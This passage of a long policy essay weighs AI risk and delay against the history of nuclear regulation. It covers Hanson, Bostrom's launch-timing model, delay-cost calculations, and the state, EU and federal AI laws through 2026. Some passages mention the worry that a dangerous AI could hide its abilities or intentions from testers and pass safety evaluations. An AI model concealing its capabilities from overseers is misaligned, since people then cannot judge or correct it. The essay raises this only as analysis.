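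Alexander's best point is that people can't learn from a mistake that kills them all, and it doesn't depend on the Kelly criterion. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely extinction is, and the comparison with nuclear power is relevant to that question too, in a different way.

### Hanson on why AI always looks special

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long debated AI risk, puts AI in the reference class of big changes, meaning that he uses past big changes to predict how AI will go. In *This time is always different*, he observes that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented in some respect. The people who feared each change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and could describe how the new one might lead to enormous losses. They often managed to block it in some region for a time, and on average those regions did badly. Hanson therefore wants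 concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than earlier changes.

He considers the usual reasons for excluding AI from the reference class and rejects some outright. He doesn't think AIs will be an alien species, merge into a single agent, or have effects that are impossible to forecast. He would deal with lost jobs through insurance and use legal liability to discourage the worst outcomes. Other differences, such as greater intelligence or faster change, may be real, but he doesn't see why they would exclude AI, since most earlier changes had unprecedented features too.

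Hanson also regards AIs as humanity's descendants. He thinks they are inheriting human values, including some respect for their ancestors, because companies train them on human writing. People expect their descendants to disagree with them and eventually to win, and he would be as indulgent toward AIs. He admits that AIs might kill their human ancestors but calls this "hardly something to expect".

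He also argues against a pause. He knows of no committee that held back a change until it seemed good and then allowed it; such committees have typically kept blocking it. A committee able to enforce a worldwide pause would need frighteningly large powers. And people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they wouldn't learn much during a pause.

When a reader asked which changes people had blocked indefinitely, the answer in the comments was nuclear energy. Another reader pointed out that the United States has 94 working reactors. The nuclear record supports Hanson's claim that regions can suffer when they block a change, but it is weaker support for his claim that the blocking never ends, since the NRC licensed new reactors in 2012 and is now loosening its rules.

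His track record offers little evidence about extinction, the risk at issue in the AI debate. If some past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so any list people compile will show no extinctions. Such a list also leaves out disasters that opponents prevented. Few of the old fears were about extinction anyway. According to *On AI Doom*, scientifically serious worries about the end of humanity began only with nuclear weapons. That leaves a handful of relevant cases, rather than the hundreds someone might list by counting every worry about trains or electricity.

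Even a long record without disasters can't exclude a small risk. Under a rule of thumb that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, the chance that the next case is a disaster after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2). After a hundred safe technologies, that chance is still about 1 percent. Hanson's remark that he doesn't expect AIs to kill people is compatible with a risk of 1 percent, or even 20 percent.

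*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to an earlier argument by Hanson, questions the use of past trends altogether. Whether a 100-megaton bomb could wipe out a region 300 miles wide depends on the energy it releases, and studying economic history wouldn't help answer that. This is a good reason to look at how AI might cause a catastrophe. But nobody can yet calculate what a future AI will do the way physicists can calculate a blast. People who lack a reliable model have more reason to consult the historical record, even one as incomplete as Hanson's.

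Andreessen is easier to answer, because he says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Matthew Yglesias, a columnist who agrees that activists made nuclear power uneconomic, replied to the manifesto that technology's good record doesn't make every technology good. He points out that fentanyl makers have become much more productive, and that the invention of cigarettes harmed humanity. Reactor rules may be far too strict, but some regulation is still needed to stop power companies from dumping their waste. He asks his readers to imagine that aliens with advanced technology will arrive tomorrow. Most people would be excited but also afraid, as the peoples of the Americas had reason to be when European ships appeared.

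One reader offered a narrower defense of the techno-optimists. He wrote that they accept that not all progress is good, but don't trust activists and officials to decide which progress to allow. The history of nuclear power somewhat supports that distrust. But if officials don't decide, the decision falls to companies that profit from going ahead.

### What a year of delay costs

Hanson and Andreessen are right that waiting also kills people if AI would have saved them, which Alexander's gambling example leaves out. A simple calculation shows how much waiting would have to reduce the risk of extinction to justify those deaths.

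About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Suppose AI would prevent a share s of those deaths, and that a delay of T years lowers the chance of extinction by Δ. The delay costs 60 million × s × T lives and saves 8.2 billion × Δ lives on average. Counting only people now alive, it is worth it if

Δ > (60 million × s × T) / 8.2 billion.

The table gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would justify a delay, in percentage points.

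| Share of deaths AI would prevent | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 0.073 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.0073 | 0.073 |

If AI would put an end to death, a one-year delay has to reduce extinction risk from, say, 10 percent to below 9.27 percent to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent one death in a hundred, still a great medical achievement, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. This is a problem for accelerationists, because a delay does less harm if they expect less from AI, while the greatest benefits they hope for assume an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

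In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a follow-up to the post that Alexander answered, Aaronson gives about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI will be a central cause of human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will be central to saving humanity. He concludes that research should proceed with extreme caution. If the risk is 2 percent and AI could prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to remove more than a third of the risk to be worthwhile. If AI could prevent only one death in a hundred, the delay would have to remove less than half a percent of the risk.

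Many specialists think the risk is higher. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extreme disaster. People's estimates differ so much that the same calculation leads them to opposite policies.

In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Matthew Barnett argues that people who consider only those now alive should prefer faster AI if they put the risk of extinction below about 15 percent. But the choice also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 15 percent and ten years of work would halve it, a gain of 7.5 points. If AI would end all death, the loss from deaths during the delay would be 7.3 points, nearly equal to the gain. If the ten years would not reduce the risk, the delay would not be worthwhile even if the risk were 50 percent.

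In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would be a ten-year delay if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Someone who shares Aaronson's estimate of a 2 percent risk and expects AI to abolish death should reject the proposal, because the delay would have to lower the risk by 7.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who shares the estimate but expects AI to prevent only a tenth of deaths could accept it if the extra time removed more than about a third of the risk.

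Jarvis and colleagues could do this kind of calculation for the German reactors because they could use past accidents to estimate the risk. AI has no comparable record of accidents, and nobody knows how much of the risk a year of research would remove.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The most detailed recent attempt is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by a philosopher who did much to make existential risk a subject of study. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building AI and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and 170,000 people already die every day.

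His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

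(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. This startling figure depends on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The best time to launch is

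t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this comes out at zero or less. He sets m₀ at 1/40 a year and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is about nine years. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon finished.

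The eight-month figure rests on a simplification that overstates the harm of waiting. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. That implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million, because most people alive today are in little danger for decades. With the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent, his formula gives a delay of about eleven years instead of eight months, or nearer ten if the death rate rises as today's population ages. A starting risk of 5 percent would still favour launching at once.

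Bostrom argues that people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with the years they already have, should generally prefer a later launch. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should usually want an earlier launch. He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have built a system that could be launched, because they can then study that system and use it to help them. He advises reaching that stage quickly, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

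Others have reached similar rules. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) recommends delaying another month when the protection gained from that month's research outweighs the danger of waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks, which is a reason not to leave the timing to whoever owns the technology.

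In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive now. A note to the online version says that an analysis including future people was part of the original plan but "might never get done". In 2003 he had calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people might live in the future. Barnett objects to that calculation. He argues that if AIs replaced humans, they might build a civilisation just as valuable, so this kind of extinction would not destroy the future as an asteroid could. One reader replied that Barnett had given no evidence that such a civilisation would be worth as much.

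In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's new paper for leaving out future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. This is a serious objection to a company launching the technology on its own judgement, but it doesn't show that waiting is better, since the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to that either.

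Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong. One danger, similar to the regulatory ratchet, is that an authority with the power to permit AI might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, especially if its members were young and healthy enough to wait. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. He thinks the danger is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

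### How the two technologies differ

The damage a reactor can do is limited. Even high estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl are in the tens of thousands. If extinction from AI is possible at all, its worst case is more than a hundred thousand times larger, which favours caution. But AI's best case is also larger than nuclear power's. A new reactor replaces another kind of power station, while an AI that cured most diseases would have no obvious substitute. A mistaken ban on AI could therefore do far more harm than the campaign against reactors did.

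The two technologies also fail differently. Instruments can detect a radiation leak, and its source is easy to identify. Engineers can then examine the plant and change the others, as they did after Three Mile Island. An AI might be in use everywhere before anyone notices a fault in it, and Häggström thinks a dangerous system may be able to hide its abilities. Safety tests offer limited help. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them.

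A danger that is hard to detect is a reason to demand evidence of safety before release instead of waiting for an accident. It also makes bad rules more likely, because regulators who can't measure it may regulate whatever they can measure instead. The NRC had a similar problem with tiny doses of radiation, whose effects nobody could detect.

The speed of AI development also has mixed effects. Because companies can train a new model in months, a rule may be out of date soon after it takes effect, and a government that waits for a disaster may have little time to respond. The nuclear industry lost skills during the long halt in reactor building, but a short pause in AI need not do the same damage, because chips and algorithms could keep improving while large training runs stopped. Bostrom warns that this improvement might make progress sudden once the pause ended.

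AI is also much easier to move than nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that other countries can usually notice when someone ships reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border. Once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can do very little to stop it spreading. Control of the technology is widely dispersed, since companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. The best opportunity for control is before release, because training an advanced model requires specialised chips, and the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

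For this reason, a national pause on AI training would have smaller benefits and harms than its supporters and critics expect. When Germany closed its reactors, its own coal plants replaced much of the lost power. If one country stopped training AI models, its hospitals could probably still use foreign ones, unless it banned those too. But foreign companies could also continue the dangerous work, so the pause might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

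A worldwide pause could deprive everyone of AI's benefits, would require the kind of enforcement that worries Hanson, and is hard to negotiate. Under some of the conditions modelled in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two rival countries would both rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will carry on and win. If the danger is great enough, however, a country does better to pause whether or not its rival does. Governments that opposed nuclear power never faced this dilemma, because a reactor in France did not make it more dangerous for Italy to go without one.

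## AI laws so far, set against what the comparison predicts

In the fourth step of their argument, the critics predict that AI safety advocacy will lead to the kind of regulation that reactors got. Readers can test this prediction by comparing the AI laws that governments have passed with nuclear licensing.

### How a pause might become permanent

Matthew Barnett quantified the forecast in 2023, giving a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting them. He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could order a temporary halt and then extend it. Or they could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that developers gave up, which is how he describes the NRC's treatment of reactors.

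His example of a temporary halt is the German moratorium of March 2011. After the Fukushima accident, Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors offline for three months, but they never restarted. The precedent is weaker than it looks. The halt became permanent because parliament voted that summer to return to the phase-out Merkel had set aside a few months earlier, and a movement with its own party had campaigned for a phase-out for decades.

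American regulators also halted nuclear licensing twice, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and after Three Mile Island, and ended both halts within about 18 months. Barnett himself lists several short moratoriums in biology, including one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, as well as lasting halts, such as the one on above-ground nuclear weapons tests.

A halt to AI might be harder to end than a halt to reactor licensing. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could say what it wanted fixed, but many AI safety advocates fear a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. Barnett doubts that developers could prove their systems safe within decades if a law required that proof before a halt could end. Like Bostrom, he warns that progress could jump once a halt ended, so officials might grow more afraid to lift it the longer it lasted. He also expects people with other motives, such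 as protecting jobs, to defend the halt.

Barnett thinks a very long pause in AI development would require something close to a world government, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to develop, disagrees. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, Heninger says, regulation stifled one industry while the rest of the economy kept growing. He thinks the same could happen to AI, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and because when one country shuts down a cluster of skilled researchers, the work does not usually move abroad.

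Heninger's dates are off, since dozens of reactors opened after 1978, but his argument only requires that new projects stopped. The countries that kept building are a bigger problem for it. He says they still use designs from before 1970, but the Westinghouse reactor at Vogtle is a much later design, and China has built it too. Barnett similarly objects that a ban on dangerous AI fails if someone can train it in Switzerland, whereas a city can ban new housing even if its neighbours keep building.

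Heninger means to reassure people who want to stop AI. Critics of AI safety can read the same argument as a warning, because it makes step 4 more believable. Governments are unlikely to set up a world police state to stop AI, but they have often set up strict agencies.

### Did the NRC prevent accidents by preventing plants?

In a 2023 summary of a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander wrote that regulation fails in a predictable direction, by preventing good things along with bad ones. He said that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created in 1975, and he attributed this to the agency preventing anyone from building a plant until 2023. He thought that people who fear AI may destroy the world should perhaps accept a similar regulator.

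The history doesn't support him. The Three Mile Island meltdown came four years after the NRC took charge. Someone could deny that this was a major accident, because so little radiation escaped, but the claim about plants is wrong. The NRC has had many reactors to regulate. Dozens opened under it, and roughly a hundred have been running since 1990, for a total of about 3,500 reactor-years without another meltdown.

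This is better news for supporters of AI regulation than Alexander's version, since it suggests that an agency can supervise a dangerous technology while people use it. His remark applies only to the reactors that companies might have ordered after 1978, and the NRC was one of several obstacles to building those.

### Four predictions that could fail

If AI regulation follows the course that critics see in nuclear power, four things should happen.

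1. Developers will need a regulator's permission before they train or release a model.
2. Standards will keep tightening, and regulators will seldom loosen them.
3. Opponents will use hearings and lawsuits to delay projects.
4. Temporary halts will outlast their original purpose.

All of these predictions could turn out to be false. For example, a country might regulate AI for decades through disclosure alone, or drop a rule after finding it useless.

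### California

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have put duties on developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors, and required a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several states then put less emphasis on legal liability and more on transparency.

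Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities.

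The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't let any official stop a company from training or releasing a model. Brookings describes this as choosing disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

The law gives some force to a large developer's promises, because the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its published plan. But the developer can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also promise less in the first place.

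### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to the nuclear model, then moved away from it. The first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would not have needed a licence or any other approval before releasing a model.

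Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature's amendment dropped the ban on risky releases, adopted most of California's wording, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, much less time than California allows. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

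One provision still resembles a licence, although it only requires registration. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mostly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state doesn't judge the model before accepting the statement. Developers must renew it every two years, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

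The registration requirement could grow into heavier regulation. The law creates an office to enforce it, allows for further rules, and requires the office to recommend changes to the law each year from 2028. The NRC's requirements also multiplied mainly through the agency's own decisions, without new acts of Congress. For now the office is tiny. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On the same occasion she said the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch. CSIS had found that this idea lost support after SB 1047 and that none of the newer state bills it studied included it. Hochul's revival of the idea six months after she signed a lighter law gives critics some reason to expect that the requirements will keep tightening.

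In the summer of 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the California and New York laws. Like those laws, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it uses California's reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. Illinois also requires an independent evaluation, which lawmakers in California and New York had considered and removed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, developers must have an audit every year from 2028. These audits aren't tied to the release of any particular model, whereas a reactor needs a permit before it can start.

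In order, the three laws look a little like a ratchet. New York shortened the reporting deadline and added registration, and Illinois added audits. But legislators weakened the California and New York bills before passing them, and Illinois returned to California's longer deadline. CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed, while the ones that became law mostly resemble what companies already do.

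The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If so, rules could tighten without a national agency, because any large state could in effect raise the standard for the whole country. No state could lower it for the others, but a federal law could override all the state laws at once.

The laws may also grow weaker without any amendment. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall outside the law. ALARA, by contrast, grew stricter over time, because the dose a plant could reasonably achieve fell as protection improved. But California requires officials to recommend each year, beginning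 in 2027, whether to update its definitions, so the threshold could come down.

Supporters of lighter regulation disagree about how much harm these laws will do. During Trump's first year back in office, Frazier and Thierer warned in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly state rules would "derail this technological revolution". But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Safety advocates may instead complain that the laws do too little. CSIS cites a Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

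### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model trained with at least 10²³ operations must document it and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European AI Office can apply these extra rules to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It calls for outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts.

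The European Union's penalties are much larger than those in the American states. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. This is the strongest power over releases in any of these laws. But unlike a reactor's owner, who has to satisfy the regulator first under nuclear licensing, a developer can train a model and put it on the market without the Commission's approval. The Commission has to find a problem before it can act.

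The EU has moved toward delaying some of its AI rules. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the original act, stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The proposal is some evidence against a ratchet, although postponing a rule that nobody has to follow yet is easier than repealing one that companies and officials have built their work around.

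### Washington

The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. California and New York let companies satisfy some of their reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but KPMG says it is unclear whether such provisions will protect state laws from challenges.

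The administration became less consistent after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which future models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". Barnett had warned about this standard because he thinks developers might never meet it. The order Trump issued in June was much milder. It set up a voluntary programme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. By then a federal centre had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

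On 12 June the government also issued an export-control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive restricted AI far more directly than anything in the state laws, and it needed no new legislation. It did not stop training, and Anthropic released successors to both models in November. Critics are right that restrictions can arrive suddenly, but this one came from an administration that opposes most AI regulation and was worried about national security.

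Some members of Congress want to go much further. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development, and warned that he and his colleagues would act if the companies did not. His bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would block new AI computing power and ban related exports. It would leave existing data centres running, so companies could keep training models with the chips they have. Congress has not passed it.

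The bill partly confirms Barnett's suspicion that a pause would attract people with other aims, since its sponsors are at least as worried about jobs as about extinction. But some people inside the industry also support slowing down. The *Free Beacon* reports that thousands of AI company employees asked Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

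### The predictions against the record

The table compares the four predictions with what has happened so far.

| Prediction | What happened with reactors | AI up to December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers need permission before training or release | Companies needed a permit to build and a licence to operate | No such requirement in the state laws or the EU act; New York will require registration, and the EU can demand that a developer withdraw a model | Mostly wrong |
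| Standards keep tightening | By 1978 the NRC was adding about 1.3 requirements per working day | Lawmakers weakened major bills, but later state laws added registration and audits | Mixed |
| Hearings and lawsuits delay projects | Challenges to the rules on emergencies added about 18 months to the wait for a construction permit | The state laws create no licensing hearings; the federal government has a task force to sue states | Wrong under these laws |
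| Temporary halts persist | Germany's three-month halt became permanent; two American halts ended | Neither the US government nor the EU has ordered a halt to training | Untested |

China comes closer to the first prediction. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment before launch, largely to control political content. Chinese developers have kept releasing new models rapidly, so requiring permission doesn't by itself stop an industry. It also matters how long the review takes and how hard it is to pass.

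The prediction about lawsuits fails, and may keep failing, because the California and New York laws don't give opponents the means of delay that nuclear regulation did. Opponents of reactors could join a licensing hearing, or sue an agency for neglecting an environmental review. Neither state's law provides for a hearing at which a regulator decides whether a model may go ahead. Both leave penalties for breaking the disclosure rules to the attorney general, and New York's expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Campaigners who want to delay a training run would therefore need some other law. Opponents of data centres have more options, because a building needs local permits.

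The prediction about halts could still come true, since no government here has yet had to decide whether to end one. Companies have stopped work on their own, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had paused training that October. But a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do.

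### Proposals to license AI like nuclear power

The laws look light partly because governments have ignored some prominent proposals. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He and two colleagues at OpenAI also suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A licensing agency would have immediately fulfilled the critics' first prediction. It might also have suited OpenAI, since a large company can afford to apply for a licence more easily than a new competitor.

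Heidy Khlaaf, one of the safety engineers who credit strict regulation for nuclear power's low death rate, wrote a sceptical essay on regulating AI like nuclear energy. Nuclear licensing is very demanding. Before a reactor starts, its operator has to present evidence that the safety systems will work and that a serious accident is very unlikely. If AI were licensed in the same way, companies would have to present equivalent evidence for their models.

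David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, renewed the comparison with nuclear power after resigning from the company. He wrote in an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Engadget, 2026) quoted his demand for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

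Engadget's headline may make Robinson sound more supportive of the NRC than he is. The News International says he blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says he wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants. A company could adopt that kind of caution without a licensing agency. Robinson also complained that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). The slow, careful planning he demands would still delay releases, so accelerationists have reason to object to it even without government involvement.

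*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most concern weapons, the arms race or international agreements. A newer group concerns domestic safety rules and treats agencies such as the NRC as possible models. Researchers in this group want a regulator with deep technical expertise that oversees AI from development to deployment. Some recommend "affirmative safety", the nuclear practice of making developers show that certain risks stay below a set limit. Others borrow the nuclear industry's insurance rules and its system for reporting accidents.

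Hatz argues that an analogy between two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because it can also show people what to avoid. She mentions the 1946 Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. She describes the researchers who write about domestic safety as quite optimistic, but her review doesn't discuss how nuclear rules may have stopped new construction. A proposal to copy the NRC needs to address Bernard Cohen's complaint that rules changed while a plant was half built.

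Requiring affirmative safety would make what Barnett fears much more likely. A reactor designer can estimate how often a pump will fail and what happens when it does, but an AI developer has no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will deceive its makers. A law that required near-certainty might force companies to stop for decades, while one that accepted the tests they can run today might let a dangerous model pass. The effect of a licence would therefore depend heavily on the standard of proof.

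### Why light rules now don't settle the matter

The comparison predicts what will happen over decades, and most of these laws are less than two years old. American nuclear regulation also began gently. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came 17 years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and utilities placed their last reactor orders 24 years after the act. Counting from California's 2025 law, AI would reach the 24-year mark in 2049.

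AI regulation today resembles early nuclear regulation. CSIS attributes the similarity of AI rules across jurisdictions to years of consultation among the same companies, officials and experts. Nuclear companies and their regulators were also on comfortable terms until about 1970. Someone who judged nuclear regulation by its first few years would have missed nearly everything that critics now complain about.

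A rough calculation shows how little the evidence so far should change anyone's mind. Suppose that, if nuclear-style restrictions were eventually coming, there would be an 80 percent chance that the first laws would look as light as these. Suppose the chance would be 95 percent if no such restrictions were coming. Someone who began with a 50 percent expectation of them, the top of Barnett's range, should now expect them with a probability of

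(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.46.

Someone who started at 10 percent should drop to about 9 percent. The 80 and 95 percent figures are only illustrations, but light early laws can only be weak evidence as long as both sides expected them.

Some evidence should arrive well before 2049. New York's office may write rules that go beyond disclosure, or it may remain a small registry. Illinois will have its first compulsory audits in 2028, and other states may copy or reject them. The European Commission may order a company to withdraw a model, which would show what it takes to return the model to the market. If governments loosen a rule after finding that it does little good, as the NRC now proposes to do with ALARA, the case for a ratchet will weaken.

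The slow timetable is also a problem for the critics. Developers release new models every few months, so gradually tightening regulation that took twenty years to stop them would come too late to prevent most of AI's potential benefits. It would also come too late for the advocates who fear a catastrophe within the next few years. Regulation would have to tighten much faster than it did for nuclear power to hold AI back as much, perhaps after a single frightening accident.

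## Accidents, opinion surveys and local protest

According to a rival account of nuclear history, meltdowns turned the public against reactors, and campaigners mostly benefited from a loss of trust that the industry had brought on itself. If that is right, people who try to prevent an AI disaster are protecting AI from the event most likely to stop it. Pollsters were asking Americans about nuclear power long before the first famous accident, so their results can be used to test part of this account.

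### Opinion before and after Three Mile Island

Most Americans were hopeful about nuclear power at first. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* summarises surveys from the Roper Center's archive. In 1957, 20 percent of respondents were almost sure that nuclear power would bring great benefits, and another 56 percent thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely. In 1976, 48 percent favoured building more nuclear plants and 31 percent were opposed.

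Support for nuclear power was already falling before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the ten months that followed. The Harris poll regularly asked whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by October 1978 the ratio was two to one. The accident cut their lead from 26 points to 1. By August the lead was back to 19 points. It disappeared twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and stood at 12 in January 1980.

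People felt differently about a plant near their own home. Gallup found that 45 percent of Americans opposed one in their area in June 1976, and 60 percent in April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. At least part of this rise seems to have come earlier. Harris found 56 percent opposed and 35 percent in favour in October 1978, five months before the accident, and the answers had hardly changed when another poll repeated the Harris question soon after it. The sociologist Eugene Rosa also stresses, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, that majority opposition to local plants came before Three Mile Island.

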